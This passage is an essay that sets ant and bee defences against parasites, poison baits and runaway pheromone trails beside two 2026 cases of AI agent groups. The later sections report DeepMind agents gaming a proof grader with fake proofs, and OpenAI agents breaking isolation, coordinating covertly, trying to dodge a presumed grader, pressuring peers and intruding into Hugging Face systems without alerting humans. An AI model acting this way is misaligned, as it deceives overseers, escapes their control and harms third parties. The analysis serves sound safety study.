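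Another defence is to remove the parasite's eggs. The clearest figures come from birds. *Host learning selects for the coevolution of greater egg mimicry* describes an experiment in which American robins rejected 21 of 24 model eggs that looked like those of the parasitic cowbird, but only 2 of 21 that looked like their own. They were then more likely to reject a deep blue egg just after seeing a cowbird-like egg (18 of 23) than after seeing a robin-like one (9 of 20). Egg rejection can therefore work very well against eggs that look different from the host's, but it does little against a close match. Egg-laying bumblebee workers eat any eggs they did not lay themselves. They would eat a cuckoo bumblebee's eggs too, but she kills most of these workers first.

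Captive *Temnothorax* workers sometimes kill their captors' brood. *Enslaved ants* describes an early observation in which host workers cared for a slave-maker's brood until the pupae matured, then killed every worker that emerged. In later laboratory work by Achenbach and Foitzik, captives of three host species destroyed up to two thirds of the slave-makers' female brood. The killing can't restore the captives' own colony, but it might benefit their relatives in nearby nests by leaving fewer raiders to attack them. It could also be a side effect of the pupae smelling foreign. Slave-maker colonies need only a handful of raiders, so even heavy losses may not stop the raids.

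Selection on hosts is also often weaker than selection on parasites. A cuckoo bumblebee that never gets into a nest leaves no offspring, while many host colonies never meet a parasite. The pressure on hosts varies widely between places. One cuckoo species had usurped 28% of its host's nests at one site, and another species had usurped nearly 79% at a different site.

### Mistakes without conflict

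None of these deceptions requires a conflict of interest among the hosts. In some insects, workers kill their queen because the colony can then produce more males. When the *Lasius* workers killed theirs, neither they nor their mother benefited. The workers had been raising siblings, with an average relatedness of 0.5, and ended up raising unrelated young. A colony of clones would have just as strong a reason to protect its queen and would lose just as much by making the same mistake.

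Conflict among hosts can hinder a parasite. Bumblebee workers eat eggs because they compete to lay them, and ant workers that attack would-be queens also kill parasitic caterpillars.

Workers that judge arrivals in the same way also protect a colony less than the same number of workers judging independently. Suppose a caterpillar meets ten workers, and each has a 20% chance of rejecting it. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one rejects it is 1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or 89%. If all ten have learned the same odour and apply the same threshold, they all accept it or all reject it, and the chance stays at 20%. Real colonies fall between these two cases, because nestmates learn a common odour but differ in how readily they attack.

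## Poison baits, false trails and ant mills

A colony's own foragers carry poison bait into the nest and share it as food, so the bait avoids the odour check that social parasites have to get past. A false scent trail leads workers away from food, and a trail that closes into a circle can keep army ants walking until they die. In each case, harm spreads through a channel that normally helps the colony, just as a cheat can spread among AI agents through a shared library of solutions.

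### From forager to queen

Most ants in a colony, including the queen, collect no food and depend on mouth-to-mouth feeding, or trophallaxis. A forager that finds sugar water stores it in her crop, a pouch that holds food before digestion. Back in the nest, she brings some up for her nestmates, who pass part of it on to others. Nurses, the workers that look after the brood, feed the queen.

A poison that kills foragers on the spot leaves the queen alive to replace them. To reach her, a bait poison has to act slowly enough for foragers to share it. It also has to be palatable, because an ant that tastes something wrong will stop drinking, and still kill after several ants have divided the dose.

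Suppose a forager drinks bait containing 100 units of poison, and each ant passes on half of what she receives. The first nestmate gets 50 units, the nurse 25 and the queen 12.5. If each step takes four hours, the poison takes 12 hours to reach the queen, so a poison that kills within an hour never reaches her. A slow poison that takes 20 units to kill an ant would kill the forager and the first nestmate, who keep 50 and 25 units, but not the nurse or the queen, who end up with 12.5 each.

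Doubling the concentration would give the queen 25 units, but the forager would drink 200 and might die sooner or refuse the bait. A good bait poison therefore works slowly over a wide range of doses. In a real colony, many workers feed the queen, so small doses can add up.

Suiter, Gochnour and colleagues (2021) report in *Alternative Methods of Ant (Hymenoptera: Formicidae) Control* that a bait with only 0.001% of the insecticide thiamethoxam controlled Argentine ants about as well as a standard spray.

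Poison can also spread by touch. In one experiment that Suiter and colleagues describe, researchers exposed a single black carpenter ant to fipronil, a relatively slow insecticide, and put her with 50 others. All 50 died within four days. The researchers put 20 of the dead ants with 50 new ones, and 90% of the new ants died within four days. They then sprayed workers from eight wild colonies and returned them within an hour, and their nestmates accepted them. A week later, the number of foragers on the colonies' trees had fallen by 97%. After two weeks, there was no activity at any of the eight colonies. The counts do not show directly whether the queens had died.

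Ants normally keep their nests clean by carrying dead nestmates out to refuse piles, but they may pick up poison from the corpses. In Argentine ants, the chemicals that prompt this removal are on every worker's body throughout her life, but living workers also give off two compounds, dolichodial and iridomyrmecin, that mask them. The masking compounds evaporate soon after death, and nestmates then remove the body. Benjamin Gochnour and his colleagues coated paper wicks with chemicals from dead ants and added the insecticide fipronil. Workers carried the wicks off as readily as real corpses, and generally died in greater numbers than workers in untreated groups.

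None of these routes depends on kinship. Argentine ants share food with nestmates they are barely related to, and a colony of clones that shared food as freely would spread the poison just as well.

### Baiting in the field

Researchers have tried many sprays, granules and baits against Argentine ants around houses. Suiter and colleagues report that all gave some relief, but many began to lose their effect after six to eight weeks, partly because the ants live in supercolonies. Fipronil sprays worked best, and feeding activity was still 80–90% lower at that point. Pest controllers use baits less often than sprays because baits take more work and are slightly less effective, but sprays wash into streams and can poison aquatic animals.

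One trial at ten infested homes compared a commercial thiamethoxam bait with the same bait plus (*Z*)-9-hexadecenal, a synthetic chemical that attracts Argentine ants. The ants ate two to three times as much of the scented bait. By the fourth week, ant activity had fallen by 74% with the scent and 42% without it. For ethical reasons the researchers left no home untreated. Other causes, such as the weather, could therefore explain part of both declines, so the difference between the two baits is better evidence than either figure alone.

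The ants around one house are a tiny part of a supercolony. Workers share food only with nearby ants, so bait at one house will not kill queens several streets away, and ants from next door can move in after the baited ants die. To eradicate a supercolony, people would have to treat its whole territory before the survivors could spread back.

The largest attempt to eradicate an ant with bait failed. In the 1960s and 1970s, US agencies tried to get rid of imported fire ants by dropping bait containing the slow-acting poison mirex from aircraft over tens of millions of hectares of the South. The bait killed most colonies where it fell, but fire ants recolonised the treated land. Mirex also persisted in the environment and built up in wildlife, and regulators ended its use in the late 1970s.

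Termite control often uses a different kind of slow poison. Termite workers moult throughout their lives, and chemicals such as hexaflumuron stop them from making chitin, the main structural material of the new skin. A poisoned worker seems healthy until its next moult and then dies. The time of death depends mostly on the date of the moult, so a large dose doesn't kill much sooner than a small one. This gives the worker weeks to pass the chemical on. The king and queen no longer moult, but they starve once too few workers are left to feed them. The method doesn't kill adult ants, because they never moult.

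In the 1990s, Nan-Yao Su and his colleagues used hexaflumuron baits to eliminate subterranean termites from the Statue of Liberty National Monument. In practice, "elimination" means inspectors stop finding termites. A colony that has moved away can look eliminated at first, so these programmes need long monitoring.

Foragers will also carry poisoned prey into the nest. Grzegorz Buczkowski treated live termites with fipronil and gave them to ants as food. A single treated termite could kill a small laboratory colony of several hundred workers. When he released treated termites in the field, ant activity almost disappeared within three to four weeks.

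### How a trail reinforces itself

A trail pheromone is a chemical that ants leave on the ground and other ants tend to follow. An ant that has fed lays pheromone on her way home. Others follow it to the food and add more as they return, which attracts still more ants. This positive feedback lets a colony exploit a new food source quickly. According to *Trail Pheromone of the Argentine Ant*, Argentine ants bring nestmates to food faster than native competitors do.

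Jean-Louis Deneubourg and his colleagues studied the feedback by giving Argentine ants a bridge with two branches to the same food. At first the ants used both branches about equally, but eventually nearly all of them took the same one. In the equation that the team published in 1990, the chance that an ant takes branch A is

*P*<sub>A</sub> = (*k* + *A*)<sup>*n*</sup> / [(*k* + *A*)<sup>*n*</sup> + (*k* + *B*)<sup>*n*</sup>]

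where *A* and *B* are the amounts of pheromone on the two branches. A larger *k* means that it takes more pheromone to influence the ants, and a larger *n* means that they respond more sharply to a difference. *The Trail Less Traveled*, a simulation study, includes *k* = 20 and *n* = 2 among the values it compares.

With those values, if A has 10 units and B has 5, the chance of taking A is 30²/(30² + 25²), or 59%. If A has 100 units and B has 50, the ratio is the same but the chance rises to 75%.

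A lead grows only if the stronger branch attracts a larger share of the ants than it has of the pheromone. With 18 units on A and 12 on B, A has 60% of the pheromone but attracts 58.5% of the ants, so its lead shrinks. With 60 and 40 units, A again has 60% but now attracts 64%, so its lead grows. A very small lead grows only when the total exceeds 2*k*/(*n* − 1), which is 40 units here, and would not grow at any total if *n* were 1.

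The total amount of pheromone levels off when evaporation removes as much as the ants add. When *n* = 2 and the total is over 40 units, the traffic settles at an unequal split where *A* × *B* = *k*².

| Total pheromone on both branches | Share of ants on the busier branch |
|---|---|
| 40 units or less | 50% |
| 50 units | 80% |
| 100 units | 96% |
| 200 units | 99% |

A small increase in traffic can therefore turn an even split between two branches into a nearly unanimous choice. If the branches are identical, which one the ants choose is a matter of chance. If the branches lead to two different food sources, nearly all the ants still end up on one branch at first, but *The modelling cycle for collective animal behaviour* notes that they form a second trail when traffic rises further and the food becomes crowded.

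The equation has no term for what lies at the end of a branch. Ants do tend to lay more pheromone after finding better food, but individuals vary so much that *Combining social and private information* (Freas, Buehlmann and Spetch, 2026) calls this a noisy signal. A colony can also be slow to give up an early choice. With 100 units in total, only 4% of the ants take the other branch, so few would notice if something better appeared there. Similarly, *Ants Can Learn to Forage on One-Way Trails* says that ants seem unable to adopt short-cuts once they have a well-established trail.

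Bridge experiments show what a colony does, and several individual rules could produce the same result. Perna, Granovskiy and colleagues (2012), in *Individual Rules for Trail Pattern Formation in Argentine Ants*, filmed ants exploring an empty arena and estimated the pheromone at each point from the number of ants that had walked there. An ant turned towards the side with more pheromone, by an angle proportional to

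(*L* − *R*)/(*L* + *R*)

where *L* and *R* are the amounts just ahead of her on the left and right. She therefore turns equally far for 30 units against 10 as for 300 against 100. This is a milder response than Deneubourg's equation seems to require, but Perna and colleagues showed that a similar curve emerges when ants following this rule also make random errors in direction. A colony can thus reach a nearly unanimous choice even though no single ant responds very strongly.

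### Synthetic trails

*Thigmotaxis Mediates Trail Odour Disruption* suggests that Argentine ants' dependence on trails could be their weak point, so people might control them by making the trails impossible to follow. The idea comes from moth control, in which growers fill an orchard with synthetic sex pheromone so that males cannot find females.

Most trials have used (*Z*)-9-hexadecenal, the chemical that improved the bait at the ten homes. Researchers long believed that it was part of the natural trail. According to Suiter and colleagues, later work did not detect it there and found that the trail consists of dolichodial and iridomyrmecin, the same compounds that mask the signs of death on a living worker. This fits an earlier finding that the pure chemical was 200 times less active than an extract of ants' abdomens containing the same amount of it. Perna and colleagues cite that finding,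 though they still took (*Z*)-9-hexadecenal to be the active ingredient.

The chemical still disrupts trails at high concentrations. When researchers released it beside a column of ants in the field, the ants ran chaotically and abandoned the natural trail. In larger plots, the ants became worse at finding food and recruiting nestmates to it, and other ant species competed with them more successfully. One slow-release formulation kept working for 14 days.

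The longest trial that Suiter and colleagues describe took place in Japan, in plots of 100 square metres. Monthly releases reduced foraging by 70% from April to November. The number of ants in the plots did not fall, probably because others moved in from untreated ground. In a follow-up study, numbers fell only when the researchers also put out toxic bait. Nishisue and colleagues concluded that treatment would have to cover a whole area to affect a supercolony.

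The turning rule may explain the disruption. An ant with 30 units of pheromone on her left and 10 on her right has a contrast of 20/40, or 0.5. If a synthetic scent that smelled the same added 360 units to each side, the contrast would be 20/760, or about 0.03, and she would hardly turn at all. But (*Z*)-9-hexadecenal isn't part of the natural trail, so it may instead distract ants by attracting them more strongly than the trail does. The field trials measured the effect on the ants' behaviour but did not establish its cause.

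There is less evidence for other species. In laboratory tests on the red imported fire ant, high concentrations of one component of its trail pheromone made workers slower to find food and less likely to carry it back to the nest. *Pheromone-Mediated Social Organization and Pest Management of the Red Imported Fire Ant* says that nobody has systematically tested the method under complex field conditions, and that cost and chemical stability limit its use.

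### Army ants that walk in a circle

Army ants can trap themselves on a trail without human interference. A single *Eciton burchellii* raid can include up to 200,000 nearly blind foragers, each relying almost entirely on the pheromone left by others. If a group loses contact with the main column, its leading ants may come across the trail of the ants behind them and follow it. The trail then forms a closed loop, which biologists call a mill, and every lap adds fresh pheromone.

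Couzin and Franks (2002), in *Self-organized lane formation and optimized traffic flow in army ants*, explain that ant mills form when a moderate number of ants are cut off in a confined space, either in a laboratory or during an exceptionally severe rainstorm. At first the ants walk in both directions. In their simulation, chance gives one direction a small majority, and ants going the other way meet more traffic head-on and turn around. The majority grows until all the ants move in the same direction. The same tendency probably helps a colony choose the direction of a raid.

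In *A unique case of circular milling in ants*, Schneirla (1944) analysed a mill that formed in the open on Barro Colorado Island in Panama and compared it with the circular trails of processionary caterpillars and the milling of schooling fish.

The naturalist William Beebe measured a much larger mill in British Guiana (now Guyana) around 1920. He and his companions had used chemicals to kill about three quarters of a colony nesting beside their outhouse. The next morning he found the survivors marching in a column up to six ants wide, many of them carrying eggs or larvae. He followed the column down to the river and back, and found that it formed a closed loop.

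The circle was 1,200 feet (366 metres) around. Beebe timed the loaded ants at 2 to 2.75 inches a second and wrote that a lap took about two and a half hours, although at those speeds it would take one and a half to two hours. Heavy rain almost dispersed the column at noon, but the ants formed it again when the sun came out. They were still circling at midnight. By the second morning many had weakened and dropped what they were carrying.

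Some of Beebe's ants escaped the circle. A few exhausted ants eventually strayed from the route, others followed their scent, and the survivors moved off along the beach into the jungle. The trail following that had kept them in the circle also led them out of it. The biologist Frédéric Delsuc, quoted in Hern's *Circular mills* (2013), describes smaller mills in which ants run in a dense circle until they all die of exhaustion.

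Delsuc (2003) argues that selection has not removed this harmful behaviour because army ants are trapped by their evolutionary history. They always forage in groups, they move their nests often, and their queens have no wings. These traits depend on one another, so a colony could not easily lose one. Mills are an occasional harmful result of a very successful way of hunting.

When Delsuc wrote, the genetic evidence suggested that all army ants had inherited these traits from one ancestor. *Independent evolution of a living bridge in the old world army ant lineage* states that the traits instead evolved separately in the New World and the Old World. Even so, each group may have been unable to lose them since.

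Selection against mills may also be weak. If a mill kills 1,000 of a colony's 200,000 foragers, the colony loses 0.5% of its foragers, none of which would have founded a colony. A mutation that made every ant follow trails less faithfully would prevent some mills but could make every raid less efficient. This is a plausible inference, but it depends on how often mills occur and how many ants they kill.

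### What stops a runaway trail

Evaporation removes pheromone trails that ants have stopped using. If half of the pheromone evaporates every 30 minutes, 100 units fall to about 6 in two hours. But evaporation cannot end an ant mill while the ants keep renewing the trail. It does not protect a colony from a slow poison either, because the foragers come home alive and lay pheromone as they would for any good food.

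Ants also make mistakes when following trails. In a test with the black garden ant *Lasius niger*, *Effect of Trail Bifurcation Asymmetry and Pheromone Presence or Absence* reports that 336 of 570 ants, or 59%, chose the branch marked with pheromone. Couzin and Franks note that such errors may benefit some species, because ants that lose the trail can discover new food. Army ants very rarely make these errors, so few of them leave a trail that leads nowhere.

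Memory can also protect an experienced forager from a false trail. Freas and colleagues describe an experiment on the giant tropical ant *Paraponera clavata*, in which one branch of a Y-shaped maze led to sugar water and the other to plain water. Researchers then switched the paper floors so that the pheromone pointed the wrong way. Most inexperienced ants followed the pheromone, but most experienced ants went where they had found food before. Ants of another species relied more on pheromone in dim light, when they could see less of the route. But memory may also bring a forager back to a bait station where the food seemed good.

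Some ants may mark bad routes. Pharaoh's ants, *Monomorium pharaonis*, seemed to leave a "no entry" signal where a trail forks towards an unrewarding branch. They chose neutral paper more often than paper from such a branch, and they turned back more often when they touched the paper from the branch. *The Bayesian superorganism* says that this repellent lasts more than twice as long as the ants' short-lived attractant, and that it could stop a trail from becoming too strong. In simulations, a repellent makes foraging more flexible, but this doesn't show that Pharaoh's ants have one, and Freas and colleagues report that later attempts to reproduce the signal at forks failed.

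### Do ants learn to refuse poison?

Ants can learn from immediate punishment. In an experiment on *L. niger* that Freas and colleagues review, one arm of a maze led to sugar and the other to bitter quinine, an electric shock or both. The punished arm changed sides between trials, so the ants could not rely on remembering its position. When their trail pheromone marked the punished arm, they gradually learned to ignore the pheromone, and their initial preference for that arm fell to chance, but they did not learn to avoid it. They did learn to avoid the punished arm when an ordinary odour marked it instead.

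Colonies also abandon trails that lead to punishment. Because of the failed replications, Freas and colleagues suggest that the main reason may be individual ants' memories of the bad experience rather than a repellent mark.

It is less clear whether ants learn to avoid slow baits. Quinine and shocks act within seconds, but a slow poison takes hours or days, by which time the ant has fed many times and may be too ill to forage. It therefore probably has little chance to connect the illness with the bait, though this is inferred from the maze experiments, which did not use slow poisons. Ants would more easily learn to avoid a bait that tastes bad or works too quickly.

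Inherited resistance needs different evidence. Workers leave few or no offspring, so a gene variant that made them refuse a bait or survive it would spread mainly by helping their colony live to raise more queens and males. This could happen, but a bait can also stop working because ants moved in from outside, as they probably did in the Japanese plots, or because the bait dried out or missed some nests. Researchers could test for resistance by taking ants from treated and untreated areas, raising their young in the same laboratory and offering the young fresh bait. If the young of ants from treated areas ate less, or survived the same dose more often, the difference would probably be inherited.

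## Groups of AI agents: two cases from 2026

In September 2026, Davide Paglieri and five colleagues at Google DeepMind published *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, which describes how a cheat spread among AI agents through a shared library. An AI agent is a model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor, with little human help. In August, researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had reported that some agents in a larger group of OpenAI agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest.

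### One hundred copies and a flawed grader

Paglieri's team gave 71 mathematical problems to 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agents had to write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. According to the technology site tbreak, the agents had the same parameters and core instructions, but each had a randomly assigned persona with its own area of mathematics. They could use a public bulletin board, private messages and a library that automatically stored every accepted proof. Their instructions forbade cheating and warned that the organisers would detect it and give no credit.

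According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the run began at 11:18, and by 12:15 the agents had honestly solved 37 problems. An agent called prover-theta then discovered that it could change what the symbols in a theorem meant, so that the statement became trivially true and still passed the automatic checks. Its false proofs went into the library, where agents looking for good techniques worked out the trick. Within 27 minutes, agents had "solved" the other 34 problems, or one every 48 seconds, compared with one every 92 seconds before, even though the remaining problems were presumably harder.

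The researchers sorted the agents into four groups.

| Group | Agents | Response to the cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9 | Ignored the rule and used it |
| Converts | 5 | Refused at first, then used it |
| Whistleblowers | 24 | Refused, and warned others, complained or stopped work |
| Unaware | 62 | Never noticed it and kept working on real proofs |

Only 38 agents knew about the cheat. Of those, 24 (63%) opposed it and 14 (37%) used it. We can't tell what the other 62 would have done.

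The agents therefore behaved differently despite having identical parameters. They had different personas, read different messages and came across the cheat at different times. The same kind of split appeared in other runs. Clonal raider ants likewise differ from one another in how they respond to the same larvae.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, lists the reasons honest agents gave for changing sides. Some saw false proofs enter the library and concluded that the threat was empty, and one wrote that the warning "now appears to be a bluff". Others complained that honesty wasted computing time, because a problem closed to everyone else as soon as one agent's proof passed. Others tried to compete honestly but gave up after losing several problems to quick fakes.

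All of these reasons depend on how the exercise awarded credit. Each agent earned credit for its own submissions, so each copy had a goal about its own credit, and such goals can set identical agents against each other.

### Why the objectors failed

Prover-beta examined the library, told three other agents that the proofs were fake, and stopped proving theorems until someone restored integrity. Prover-rho confirmed that the cheat worked, declined to use it, posted a public warning, filed a bug report and quit. Prover-phi demanded that the organisers strip the cheaters of credit and reopen the problems. It also guessed that the problems were a deliberate test of the agents' behaviour, so its protest is weaker evidence of how it would act without that suspicion.

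The protests did not stop the cheat. The agents sent complaints to what they thought was a line to the organisers, but nobody read them until the run ended. The agents also had no way to dispute a proof, delete it from the library or penalise the agent that submitted it. Paglieri's team called this "a failure of institutional design, not of normative capacity".

The team proposes a remedy that draws on the political economist Elinor Ostrom's work on how communities manage shared resources. It includes penalties that increase with repeated offences, a way to settle disputes, and a role for the agents in making the rules. The team argues against cutting off communication, because the open library also let honest agents discover the fraud.

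Honeybee workers eat other workers' eggs themselves, so they need no organiser. They have time to act because an egg takes three days to hatch, whereas a fake proof closed a problem at once. Deleting fakes would therefore have helped only if it also reopened the problems. A cheater who could delete proofs could have deleted genuine ones, so the agents would have needed a reliable way to decide who was right.

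Some agents that cheated also proposed fixes to the grader. Similarly, a honeybee worker can eat other workers' eggs and lay her own, so an agent that supports enforcing a rule will not necessarily follow it.

### The OpenAI message board

For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reviewed about 1,300 transcripts of OpenAI agents working on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity exercises. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on these exercises and meant to keep them isolated from one another. But an estimated 30–40% of the exercises were impossible to solve in the required way, and agents stuck on them found a way to leave messages for others. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in their largest joint project, an intrusion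 into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

The exercises used several models. In the largest project, about 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public. Two agents picked at random from that project would have the same parameters about 90% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). Most cooperation was therefore between copies, but some agents worked with a different model from the same company.

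The agents soon found a shortcut to answers for all their exercises. They didn't use it because they believed that a grader would read the record of their work and reject any answer they had reached in the wrong way. OpenAI used no such grader, but hundreds of agents spent days trying to get past it. They had inferred that it existed from a paper about ExploitGym, and new agents picked up the mistake from the board.

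### Recruitment and sacrifice

One agent became the main coordinator. It had the same exercise as the agent that started the board, and that agent gave it its notes. The coordinator also had a much larger budget for continuing to run. It sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of those on the board while it was active. Agents often passed parts of their assignments on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that could be traced back to the coordinator. An ant queen doesn't give orders like these, so in this respect the group looked more like a human organisation than an ant colony.

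Some assignments were what Wijk and colleagues call "self-risking experiments", which could produce useful information for the board but might ruin the agent's own chance of passing. The coordinator appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and urged them to volunteer. One volunteer promised to report the result of its test, but the other agents never heard from it again. They concluded that the test had ended the volunteer's run and warned against repeating the test.

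Recruiters sometimes pressured agents that hesitated. One agent agreed to an experiment, then tried to delay it by two hours. Another agent told it that it had nothing left to lose and that the result would help hundreds, adding "please honor commit". The reluctant agent wrote in its reasoning that "continuity and fairness says go". The investigators believe it went ahead but did not confirm this.

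Other agents protected their own chances of success. The agent that first proposed one type of experiment abandoned its own attempt minutes before submitting because it judged the risk to its task too high.

A calculation like Hamilton's rule helps to interpret these sacrifices. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of passing, and its experiment would raise the chances of 200 other agents by one percentage point each. It gives up 0.05 expected passes and adds 2. If it values another agent's pass at a fraction *w* of its own, the experiment is worthwhile when

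2*w* > 0.05

or when *w* is above 0.025. If its own chance of passing were 50%, *w* would have to be above 0.25.

Many volunteers thought they had already disqualified themselves, so they could sacrifice their runs while caring very little about the other agents. An agent with good prospects would be a better test. The investigators describe one that agreed to an experiment despite having a very large budget left, but it too reasoned that its own prospects were perhaps "already near zero".

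### Coordination rules and conflicts

The agents used words such as HOLD, STOP and VETO to manage shared files and tools. In one team, one agent was responsible for a shared file. When the file disappeared and that agent didn't respond, a teammate announced a countdown, waited for objections and uploaded a backup. The first agent later returned, thanked the teammate and left it in charge.

The rules also failed. One agent announced a risky step and allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto. Another complained that someone had changed its work despite a HOLD. These failures fit Anthropic's observation that agents work well together when they can treat one another as tools, but struggle when they must treat one another as long-lived peers with separate goals.

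Vetoes could restrain behaviour as well as prevent accidents. One agent asked the board whether it could email a person outside the group, and dropped the idea when another agent objected on ethical grounds. That was more enforcement than DeepMind's objectors achieved, but it depended on the first agent choosing to ask and accepting the answer.

Impersonation was also a problem, because any agent could post under any other agent's name. After an accidental impersonation on 13 July, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. By the end of the day, 19 of them had sent 429 signed messages. Agents could use the signatures to check that two messages came from the same agent, whereas an ant can use colony odour only to recognise another ant as a member of the colony. Signatures work only if others check them, and at least one agent acted on a signed message without doing so.

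### Explaining the cooperation

The two groups reacted to rule-breaking very differently. A search of the OpenAI transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did. At DeepMind, 24 of the 38 agents that knew about the cheat objected to it.

Their situations differed in ways that could explain this. DeepMind's cheaters took credit away from honest agents, who had an apparent way to complain. At OpenAI, one agent's cheat could help the others pass, and the agents saw no easy way to report it. DeepMind's whistleblowers may therefore have been acting to protect their own chances as well as on principle, although those that quit or went on strike gave up any further credit.

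A common obstacle explains much of the cooperation among the agents at OpenAI. Many had impossible exercises, and a general way to get around the grader would have helped all of them. Wijk and colleagues had an AI classify the reasons 100 agents had for joining the largest project in its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons, and the investigators did not have time to check the classifications in detail.

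| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Helping peers, strengthening the group or returning favours | 21 |

The grader was an obstacle for all the agents, so unrelated agents would have had the same reason to cooperate on it. But a shared obstacle does not explain why agents helped with exercises unlike their own, or ran experiments whose results would arrive only after their own runs had ended.

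*Expected return favours* do not explain those experiments either, because an agent whose run is over can't be repaid. Explicit trades were rare, though in one, two agents agreed to run the same background task for each other. A commenter on the essay *When Models Identify as a Swarm* still thinks agents helped mainly in the hope of getting help back. This could be true of longer-lived agents, and an agent near the end of its run might still repay help it had already received. The reluctant recruit's appeal to fairness fits that pattern.

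The investigators did not notice any agents leaving the general work to others while using the results. Cheater ants do this, but selection has favoured them over many generations. The agents ran for a few days, and any free-riders among them had no offspring to spread the behaviour.

*Shared training* could have given the agents a habit of cooperating. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain situations. OpenAI also found evidence that training may have reinforced some of the behaviour behind the incident, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The habit was not confined to one set of impossible exercises. OpenAI's models had been improvising message boards since May. In mid-June, Clark reports, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's left 18,000 posts on a German wiki, where they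 asked for answers and pooled results.

Similar training may also have made communication easier. An outsider would probably not have understood the founder's terse first message, but other agents often understood such messages immediately. In an earlier essay on AI individuality, Jan Kulveit compares similar models to a person's two hands trying to fence with toothpicks, where a real fight is difficult because each hand "knows" too much about what the other will do. He suggests that similar AIs could coordinate even without messages, if each expects the others to act as it does. The DeepMind run shows a limit to this comparison, because its copies competed in earnest when the rules rewarded them separately.

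Practices spread among the agents through imitation. One OpenAI agent created a mailbox for replies, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent apparently had the same idea independently, and others copied it. Agents also treated what others did as permission. One acknowledged that a step was outside its task, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Anderson warns in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that bad behaviour that develops during a task may be correlated across instances. Copying through a shared board could produce such a correlation even among different models, so the correlation alone would not show that shared parameters caused it.

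*Identification with the group* is the explanation closest to Shulman's prediction of self-sacrificing copies. *When Models Identify as a Swarm* suggests that agents that called themselves a swarm led others to do so, and that this made the agents more willing to accept assignments and put the group first. Its evidence is a few excerpts from an OpenAI presentation, and other excerpts use more neutral terms such as "peers" and "other agents".

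The agents' written reasoning reads more like loyalty to a team than like a single mind spread over many instances, which is evidence against the strongest version of this idea. Several agents described helping the board as altruistic, which makes sense only if they saw the others as separate from themselves. The coordinator also chose a name to distinguish itself from its predecessor. However, the written reasoning may not include everything that influenced the agents.

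### What a model treats as itself

*The Artificial Self*, a paper by Douglas, Kulveit and colleagues, describes several things an AI could mean by "I". They include one conversation, the trained parameters, a character, a model together with its tools and memory, a family of successive models, and all the instances running at once. *The Artificial Self* suggests that a group that identified with all its instances might give up individual ones, "similar to how bees are routinely sacrificed for the benefit of the hive".

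*Models differ in identity propensities*, a companion post, reports two experiments. In the first, the researchers gave each of 15 models a description of what it was and asked it to rate switching to other descriptions on a scale from −2 (strongly negative) to +2 (strongly positive).

| Description offered | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Trained parameters | +0.59 |
| Character | +0.58 |
| Professional role | −0.02 |
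| Member of a research collaboration | −0.81 |
| List of rules | −0.96 |
| Self-contradictory description | −1.72 |

A reworded description of the parameters scored +0.58, almost the same as the original, so the models seem to have responded to the meaning and not just the wording.

The second experiment gave 13 models one of the six identities from the paper. On average, they chose to keep their assigned identity in 75–96% of trials, depending on the identity. Models told only their name and that they were an AI assistant preferred to switch in 84% of trials. From that starting point, 11 of the 13 preferred the character identity to all others.

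The models disagreed most about the collective identity, in which "I" means all the instances running at once. GPT-4o rated it 3.36 out of 5 from the minimal starting point. GPT-5.2 never chose to keep it when the researchers assigned it. The researchers suspect that training against self-replicating personas, which spread from one conversation to another, also made newer models dislike thinking of themselves as a collective.

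A later extension, *Incoherent AI identities can also be stable*, found that models sometimes prefer to keep a self-contradictory identity when they could switch to a coherent one. The effect was weaker in GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Models may therefore keep an identity partly because they tend to defend whatever is in their instructions, rather than because they have a settled view of what they are.

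These results make it plausible that a message board could change how agents describe themselves. *The Artificial Self* also reports that a conversation partner's assumptions can change how a model describes its own nature, and that changing a model's identity can affect its actions as much as changing its goals. But the rating experiments measured stated preferences, and they did not include Gemini 3.1 Pro or either of the models in the OpenAI incident. An agent can also work hard for a group without regarding the group as itself.

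### The missing comparison group

Neither case measures the effect of sharing parameters, because neither includes a matching group of unrelated models. DeepMind's repeated runs show that its split can recur, but they used the same setup. In the OpenAI incident, the few agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol cannot serve as that group, because they came from the same company and joined a board that copies of the other model had largely shaped.

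The OpenAI evidence is also selective. Nearly all the transcripts came from agents that used the board, and these were a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. The transcripts are therefore little evidence of how agents behaved when they found no board or ignored it. The investigators had only six days at OpenAI, and they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts. They found mistakes in its readings and worried that these were too charitable to the agents.

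A direct test would give the same tasks, tools and message board to groups of copies and to mixed groups of unrelated models with similar abilities. Each model in the mixed groups would also need to be tested in a group of its own copies, because some models may cooperate more with any partner. Agents would earn credit individually in half the groups and as a team in the other half. If copies cooperated more than mixed groups under both rules, something about their similarity would matter. If only the credit rule made a difference, incentives would be the better explanation.

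Researchers could test identification separately by training one version of a model to identify with all its copies and another to identify with a single running process, as Hao and Ho did. They could then give agents of both versions a real chance to sacrifice their own task for another instance. Some of these agents would still have a good chance of passing their own task.
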